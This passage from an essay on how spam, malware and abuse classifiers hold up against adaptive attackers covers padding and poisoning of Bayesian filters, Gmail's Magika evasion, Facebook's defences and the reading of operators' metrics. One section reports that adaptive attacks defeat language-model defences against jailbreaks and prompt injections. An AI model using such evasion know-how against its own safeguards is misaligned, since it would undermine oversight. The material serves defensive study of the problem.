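The natural response to a successful attack is to add the altered items, correctly labelled, to the training data. Lowd and Meek tried this with their two filters. Before retraining, the attack using the first good words found had made the naive Bayes filter block 63% less spam and the maximum-entropy filter almost 100% less. After retraining on 5,000 newer messages in which the spam contained such words, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack.

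This is encouraging, but the spammer in the experiment did not look for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

When Dalvi and colleagues let a spammer and a filter repeatedly adapt to each other, neither settled on a fixed strategy. In each round, the spammer studied the current filter's decisions and added the words that looked most useful for evading it. The filter then learned to associate those words with spam, so the spammer stopped using them. Once no spam contained them, the filter again treated them as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer went back to them. The filter operator's average payoff alternated between two values. Performative prediction allows for such cycles. A filter that was designed to anticipate the spammer's next move still did much better in every round than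 one that wasn't.

Evans reports preliminary results from retraining a later version of Hidost on malicious files that had evaded it:

| Version | Accuracy on test set | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Success rate of new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.83% | 0% | 100% |
| Retrained on evasive files | 99.83% | 77% | 49% |
| Retrained on evasive files and additional harmless ones | 99.83% | 0% | 100% |

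The first retrained version was harder to evade, but it flagged 77% of harmless files. Those files must have come from outside the test set, because a detector that flagged so many of the test set's harmless files could not have scored 99.83%. Adding harmless files to the training data removed the false alarms but made the detector as easy to evade as before. All three versions had the same test accuracy, although one raised too many false alarms to be usable in an office and the other two stopped none of the new attacks.

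Xu and colleagues think that features as superficial as those of PDFrate and Hidost can't support a robust detector, no matter how much data it is trained on. They recommend features based on what a file does, which an attacker can't easily change without breaking the malware.

### Language models as filters

Old tricks for evading spam filters, such as writing "v.ia.g.ra", work less well against filters built on language models than they did against the filters of 2004. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) tested several models on spam text messages that researchers had manipulated in various ways. GPT-4 correctly labelled 98.7% of the original spam and between 98.7% and 99.7% of the manipulated versions. Two open models, Mistral and Mixtral, also did at least as well on the manipulated spam as on the originals.

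However, the manipulations were probably not adaptive, because GPT-4's accuracy stayed the same or rose under every one of them. That would be unlikely if an attacker had been selecting changes because they fooled GPT-4. The figures also seem to cover only spam, so they don't show whether the models flagged legitimate messages more often too.

Howe and colleagues used adaptive attacks, and the success rate rose steadily as the attacker used more computation. They also tried adversarial training, which means repeatedly attacking a model and training it on the results. This helped, and larger models needed fewer examples to learn from it. But when the attacker and the defender both doubled their computation, the attacker benefited more. This advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually have the advantage if the trend continues in models larger than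 those tested.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past the defences of current chatbots and agents against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. A high detection rate on published jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will detect new ones. The published jailbreaks, much like the attack that Hidost survived, were written to get past other systems.

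### Laboratory attackers and real ones

Many security researchers doubt that such experiments show much about attacks in practice. Many laboratory attacks use gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would change the classifier's score. Computing them exactly requires the model's parameters. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no real attackers using gradients and summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient attacks as impractical against software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders can't see the model or freely send it test inputs.

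Documented attacks outside the laboratory are also weaker evidence of a real threat than they may seem. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews these "real-world" cases and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice. Even where the attack worked on a product in use, it was unclear who would have wanted to carry it out. A real attacker also usually has to get past a whole system, not just the classifier.

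But several of the attacks above do not use gradients. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiment used word lists and test messages, and Xu and colleagues' program made random changes and kept the ones that helped. According to *A No-Defense Defense*, Apruzzese and colleagues themselves argue that the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

Researchers who attack image classifiers often limit themselves to changes too small for people to notice, but *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers don't have to.

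*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where an attack with gradients would have been practical. Gmail uses a classifier called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right specialised scanner. Magika was an improvement by ordinary measures, as Google reports that it raised the F1 of file-type identification by 12% over earlier rules. But Google had also published the model with the same parameters that Gmail was using. The researchers could make Magika misidentify a malicious file in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes, which sent the file to the wrong scanner. They confirmed with Gmail's staff that such files could get through the entire system.

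Nasr and colleagues then helped Google deploy a more robust version. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time, though this figure is not quite comparable with the earlier one because the attacker did not have access to the deployed model's secrets. Nasr and colleagues agree with the sceptics that attacking the model is rarely the easiest way to get past a system. They aim only to make such attacks hard enough that the classifier is no longer the system's weakest part.

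Both sides of this dispute can be right, because they are talking about different quantities. Biggio and colleagues treat the bad items that reach a classifier as a mixture of ones that attackers have altered to evade it and ones that they have not. If $a$ is the altered share, $d_0$ the detection rate on unaltered items and $d_1$ the rate on altered ones, the overall detection rate is

$$(1-a)\,d_0+a\,d_1.$$

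Dalvi and colleagues' ordinary filter caught 80% of untouched spam and none of the spam with added words. If 5% of spam had added words, the filter would catch 76% of all spam, and if half did, 40%. A held-out test estimates $d_0$, the share of untouched spam caught, and an attack experiment estimates $d_1$, the share of altered spam caught. Neither estimates $a$, the share of spam that is altered, which depends on how many attackers find an attack that works and how quickly others copy it.

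## What deployed spam, abuse and malware filters show

Deployed filters receive whatever real attackers send, so their records reflect both how many attackers adapt and how much harm those attackers do. Laboratory attacks can't measure how many adapt. But operators keep most of these records themselves, and they can count only the attacks that somebody noticed.

### Early filters on live mail

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) describes two tests of an early statistical filter. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that used a message's words, about 35 phrases such as "FREE!" and about 20 other signs, including whether the message arrived at night. In the first test, the researchers trained the filter on older messages from people's saved folders and tested it on the newest 251. In the second, they trained it on one person's mail from the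 past year and tested it on everything that person received the following week.

| | Saved folders | One week of incoming mail |
|---|---|---|
| Junk caught | 98.3% | 80% (36 of 45) |
| Legitimate mail wrongly flagged | 0% | 1.7% (3 of 177) |

Both tests used messages newer than the training data, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain the difference. The saved folders lacked many legitimate messages that people had read and deleted, some of which look like junk. In the live week, two of the three wrongly flagged messages were news service stories, and the third was junk mail that somebody had forwarded.

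The fall in detection is harder to explain. The first collection was 88% junk and the week's mail was only 20% junk, and a naive Bayes filter trained on mostly junk starts with higher odds that any message is junk. The second test had only 45 junk messages, so its true detection rate could be from about 65% to 90%, but even 90% is well below the first result. Sahami and colleagues still considered the filter practical, and a user might well agree, because it cut the week's junk from 45 messages to nine.

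Later filters kept learning while in use. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam tested eleven variants of six open-source filters on 49,086 messages that one person had received from August 2003 to March 2004. The filters processed the messages in order and received feedback as they went. Cormack and Lynam conclude that such filters can remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail. An average over eight months could hide a gradual decline, but not a collapse like those of the frozen Android detectors.

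Such tests provide better feedback than most operators get. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) describes a public competition that also presented mail in order of arrival. In one version, the filter received the correct label immediately after each decision. Real users may take days to correct a mistake, or may never correct it.

### Twelve years of spam tricks

SpamAssassin is an open-source filter that combines hand-written rules with statistical methods. Each rule looks for one sign of spam, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", and raises the score of any message that contains it. The filter usually flags a message when its total score exceeds 5. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six releases of SpamAssassin on 2.2 million spam messages that decoy addresses had collected between 1998 and 2010.

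The last column below gives the share of the whole archive that each release flagged, calculated from the study's four groups of messages.

| Release | Rules | New since the previous release in the study | Archived spam flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 655 | – | 30% |
| 2003 | 591 | 283 | 39% |
| 2004 | 463 | 187 | 35% |
| 2005 | 500 | 159 | 44% |
| 2007 | 636 | 367 | 80% |
| 2009 | 475 | 92 | 87% |

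These figures understate how well the filters worked in use. The old blacklists of known spam senders were no longer available, so the researchers had to switch off the rules that relied on them. The later releases had an advantage, since their developers had already seen most of the spam in the archive.

Each release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Some old tricks persisted, and in 2010 the 2007 release still matched the most rules on more than 15% of spam. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were using old bulk-mail software or still believed the old methods worked.

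They also compared how common each sign of spam was before and after SpamAssassin had a rule for it. Subject lines in capital letters fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and invalid message IDs in the style of Microsoft Outlook fell from 23% to 1%. Other signs became more common, and five of the ten that grew most concern the greeting that one mail server sends another when it connects. Greetings that consist of four numbers, for example, rose from 2% to 9%. The ten signs that declined most were all in parts of the message that a spammer's software writes and can easily change. A greeting may be harder to fix when the spam comes from thousands of hijacked home computers.

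Guerra and colleagues attribute the declines largely to spammers' reactions to the filter. But developers tend to write a rule for a trick when it is common, and many spam trends would have faded anyway. For example, the flood of advertisements for Iraqi playing cards in 2003 ended because the sales campaign ended. The archive data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

An earlier study by Pu and Webb, which Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated on other mail, found a similar mixture. Pu and Webb followed 495 SpamAssassin tests over about three years and sorted them by what happened to the trick:

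| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 236 | 316 |
| Persisted | 64 | 197 |
| Fluctuated or showed a mixed pattern | 195 | 111 |

About half the tricks died out in each study, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. Irwin and Friedman's criteria count a trick as extinct even if it never appeared in their mail. Guerra and colleagues also cite a 2004 analysis by Sullivan, who concluded that spam changes slowly. In 2,500 messages, Sullivan found that a component that stayed constant over time accounted for 70% of the information in the SpamAssassin tests, while a changing component accounted for 16%.

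Filters updated to catch new spam can miss old spam. About 11% of the messages in the archive, mostly from before 2002, got past nearly every release. The 2007 release caught a third of them and the 2009 release almost none, probably because developers thought such spam had become too rare to need rules. Guerra and colleagues therefore suggest running old and new filters together. This would also help against the cycles in Dalvi and colleagues' game, where the spammer returned to words that the filter no longer treated as signs of spam.

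### Added words and pictures

Filter makers disagreed about whether padding spam with innocent words worked in practice. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that their opinions matched whether they sold Bayesian filters. Postini and Cloudmark, which did not, claimed that padding defeated these filters, while Process Software, which did, claimed that it had little effect. Graham-Cumming also had an interest in the answer because he developed the Bayesian filter POPFile.

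The published experiments gave mixed results. When Graham-Cumming padded a short spam message with random words, only 0.04% of the padded versions got past POPFile. Wittel and Wu got spam past the SpamBayes filter by adding 50 common English words, but the same method failed against a third filter. Critics pointed out that Wittel and Wu's test messages lacked most of the header information that real filters use.

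Feedback made padding much more effective, as it did for Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers. Graham-Cumming put a remote image in each message to learn whether it had reached the recipient. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had identified a small set of words that would get spam past the filter. Mail programs can prevent this feedback by not loading remote images.

Graham-Cumming also tried to spoil the training data of a filter that learned from its own decisions. Sending it 341,700 junk messages, each containing one made-up word, lowered its detection rate from 99.8% to just under 97%. About 100 more of the 3,417 real spam messages got through, which works out to more than 3,000 junk messages sent for each additional spam message delivered. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning of Bayesian filters was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

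Five months later, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, described a cheaper attack. POPFile counted every repetition of a word as new evidence. In one user's mail, the word "one" was slightly more typical of legitimate mail than of spam, with probabilities of 0.536 and 0.464. Repeating it 1,000 times multiplied the odds that a message was legitimate by

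$$\left(\frac{0.5356}{0.4644}\right)^{1000}\approx 10^{62},$$

which outweighed everything else in the message. Between 50% and 80% of common words leaned towards legitimate mail in the collections of long-time users, so a spammer who picked one at random would usually succeed. POPFile users normally reported that less than 1% of spam got through.

Correcting the spam filter POPFile, the usual remedy for its errors, made it worse. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spam messages that repeated "thanks", "next" and "end" 1,000 times each, then marked them as spam. POPFile then blocked an ordinary email that contained those words. Limiting how often a word counts in one message would stop the attack.

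These results show that filters of the same general type can respond very differently to the same trick. They don't show how often real spammers got past the filters, because the researchers sent the test messages themselves.

Spammers also used images to evade filters that read text. Kaspersky, a security company, singled out graphical techniques as a feature of spam in 2006. *The game goes on* (2006), a conference talk, reported that spammers sometimes evaded content filters by putting the whole message in an attached image and varying the image at random. A word-based filter then had no message text to analyze, and a filter that looked for exact copies of a known image would miss the variants.

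### Attack and response at Facebook

Attacks on social networks can spread much faster than changes in email spam, because each stolen account gives the attacker a new set of friends who trust it. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, describe the system that Facebook used in 2011, when it checked 25 billion user actions a day. They divide the contest into a cycle of four phases:

1. Attack: nobody has noticed the attack yet.
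2. Detect: the defenders have noticed it and are preparing a response.
3. Defense: the response works, and the attacker has not yet realised.
4. Mutate: the attacker looks for a way round it.

The defenders try to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. In one phishing attack, criminals used a small set of accounts to send links to a fake login page, then used the accounts they stole to send more. The system detected the attack in the eighth hour. The number of messages fell as Facebook improved its response and returned the stolen accounts to their owners.

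Stein and colleagues argue that speed can matter more than precision or the detection rate. They would rather deploy a classifier with a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when the attack might affect 100,000. Delay also makes the training data less relevant, because the attack keeps changing. Facebook's system therefore let engineers load new rules and models without restarting it. The system also updated simple counts, such as how often users had posted a link in the past hour, within about 15 milliseconds. By early 2011 the company also had a new team for the most urgent attacks, according to Facebook (2012).

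To lengthen the last two phases, the system hid its responses. A suspected phisher could still see the messages the account had sent, but the intended victims could not. Attackers therefore lacked the feedback that made padding so effective against spam filters.

The engineers also chose features that would be hard for attackers to change. Phishers first sent messages with predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered these, the phishers added punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook then used senders' IP addresses and reports from users, which forced attackers to send through networks of hijacked computers. This made the attacks harder to carry out, but similar ones continued.

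Koobface, a malicious program that spread through Facebook, ran on the account owner's computer, so IP addresses did not help against it. Facebook tried asking users of suspicious accounts to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for programs. Koobface showed the puzzle to the computer's owner with a warning that the computer would shut down unless someone solved it, and many people did.

User reports worked better. Facebook treated an account as infected if it sent many messages that a simple classifier flagged as suspicious and that many of the owner's friends marked as spam. Because attackers could file false reports, the system took account of each reporter's reputation and limited how many reports counted. According to an agenda for the @Scale engineering conference, Facebook also tracked reports by place, type of content and method of attack. This could reveal new attacks before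 its classifiers had learned to recognise them.

### Signals from other people's accounts

Facebook's later experience suggests that a classifier's features can affect how long it lasts. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) reports that attackers had sometimes adapted to new detectors within hours. The paper's classifier, DEC, looks for abusive accounts that other systems have missed. It uses more than 20,000 features, drawn largely from the people, groups and devices connected to an account. Attackers can control how many friend requests their own account sends, but not how many its friends send.

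The researchers report three very different results for DEC:

| Accounts tested | Abusive accounts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, half of them abusive | 50% | 95% |
| Random sample of all accounts, including those that other systems had caught | 98% | 95% |
| Accounts left by other systems, over one month in service | about 27% | at least 97% |

The first two rows differ mainly because most abusive accounts are easy to recognise. The share of abusive accounts probably explains much of the difference between the first and third rows. At the threshold used in the first test, DEC would have wrongly flagged about 2.6% of harmless accounts. In deployment, only about 5% of the accounts it examined were abusive, so at the same error rates its precision would have been about 50%. To keep precision above 97%, Facebook presumably used a stricter threshold, which would have caught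 fewer abusive accounts.

Reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts every day and found that 3.8% were abusive on average. With the accounts DEC had removed added back, the estimate was 5.2%, so DEC had removed about 27% of the abusive accounts. This is much better evidence than a count of blocked accounts, because a random sample includes abusive accounts that every automated system missed. The estimate still leaves out any that fooled the human reviewers.

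DEC's precision and its effect on the number of abusive accounts stayed stable throughout the month. Xu, Goossen and colleagues know of no reports that attackers adapted to it in more than two years of use. They credit its features, which would be hard to manipulate. But a month is too short to reveal slow decay, and chance alone could move the daily estimate of abusive accounts by about 0.3 percentage points.

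They also explain why a small trial can make a new classifier look better than it is. If only 1% of users receive the new protection, attackers lose little and have no reason to change their methods. When the company extends the protection to everyone, attackers adapt and performance falls. A trial on live traffic can therefore overstate later performance, just as a held-out test can.

To check precision, Facebook sometimes leaves a random group of flagged accounts alone until it can confirm the abuse. Those accounts can harm people in the meantime, so the company doesn't do this for every type of abuse.

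### Making attacks unprofitable

A filter with a modest detection rate can still be useful if attackers lose money. Limiting how much each account can send helps make attacks unprofitable. Suppose a fake account costs ten cents, each delivered message earns a tenth of a cent, and the filter stops 90% of messages. An account that sends 5,000 messages before Facebook closes it delivers 500 and earns 50 cents. An account limited to 500 messages delivers 50 and earns five cents, half of what it cost.

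The limit also gives the operator time to retrain. If attackers adapt until the filter stops only 80% of messages, the account earns ten cents and just breaks even, whereas without the limit it would earn a dollar. Attackers can open more accounts to get around the limit, as Stein and colleagues observed, but they have to pay for each one. Closing fake accounts early reduces their value further.

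This helps explain how filtering could keep working while individual models became less accurate. SpamAssassin's developers replaced outdated rules, Facebook's users reported attacks that its classifiers had missed, and attackers had to keep buying accounts and computers. A test of one frozen classifier includes none of this, so it may correctly predict the classifier's decline but underestimate how well the whole service will keep working.

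Every one of these practices takes resources and has limits. People had to spend time writing 367 new rules for the 2007 SpamAssassin release, more than half its total. DEC used 0.7% of Facebook's computing capacity, but saved more than that by removing so many abusive accounts. A small company may have too few users to report new attacks quickly, and too little traffic to tell an unusual pattern from an ordinary one.

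### Reading an operator's figures

Gmail is probably the best-known success in spam filtering, but Google has published few details that outsiders could use to check its results. In *How our spam filter works*, Jackson (2007) wrote that Gmail was keeping more unwanted mail out of inboxes than ever, despite an increase in spam aimed at it. Somanchi (2015) reported on the official Gmail blog that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox was spam, and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder.

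These results are excellent if the measurements are right. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* quotes a Google manager as saying that 50–70% of the messages Gmail receives are spam. To keep spam to 0.1% of the inbox, the filter must stop about 99.9% of spam if half of incoming mail is spam, and about 99.96% if the proportion is 70%.

But Somanchi did not explain how Google counted the spam in people's inboxes. If Google relied on users' reports, and users reported only one spam message in five, the real share would be 0.5%, and a filter that seemed to miss one spam message in 1,000 would be missing five. An average is also weak evidence of how well the filter protects the people who receive the most determined attacks.

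Gmail's 99.9% figure appears in two different claims. According to ITPro's article, Gmail blocks 99.9% of the phishing attempts "it detects". A filter that detected 1,000 of 2,000 attempts and blocked 999 would fit this description while letting just over half of all attempts through. Google's manager made a stronger claim, that Gmail is 99.9% accurate in keeping spam and phishing out of inboxes.

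Relative improvements are also hard to interpret. Google (2023) reports that a new method of turning text into numbers improved the Gmail classifier's spam detection rate by 38% over the baseline and reduced its false-positive rate by 19.4%. A detection rate can't exceed 100%, so it can rise by 38% only if it starts below about 72.5%. If Gmail was already stopping more than 99% of all spam, the 38% can't describe its overall detection rate. It may refer to one classifier in a larger system, or to a reduction in missed spam.

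Companies also choose which systems to write about and when. Facebook's engineers had more reason to publish a paper about DEC after two successful years than about the detectors that attackers had evaded within hours. Those failures appear only briefly in the paper. Averaging results from published systems would probably make deployed classifiers look more durable than they are.

Even an accurate and complete count of the spam or abuse reaching users can't show why it declined. Fawcett recounts that one wave of Nigerian money scams subsided quickly after the people responsible were arrested. Fewer of these messages would have reached users even if filter operators had changed nothing. Attackers may also leave a well-defended service for an easier target, which helps the service's users but doesn't mean that its classifier would recognise the attackers if they returned.

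All these measurements date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about attackers who use current language models. These attackers can write each recipient a different message, which weakens filters that look for repeated wording. User reports may also become less useful, because the text of one reported message would no longer identify the others. But a language model doesn't supply new IP addresses, old accounts or genuine friends, so filters that rely on these signals should hold up better, as long as attackers can't get them cheaply in some other way.
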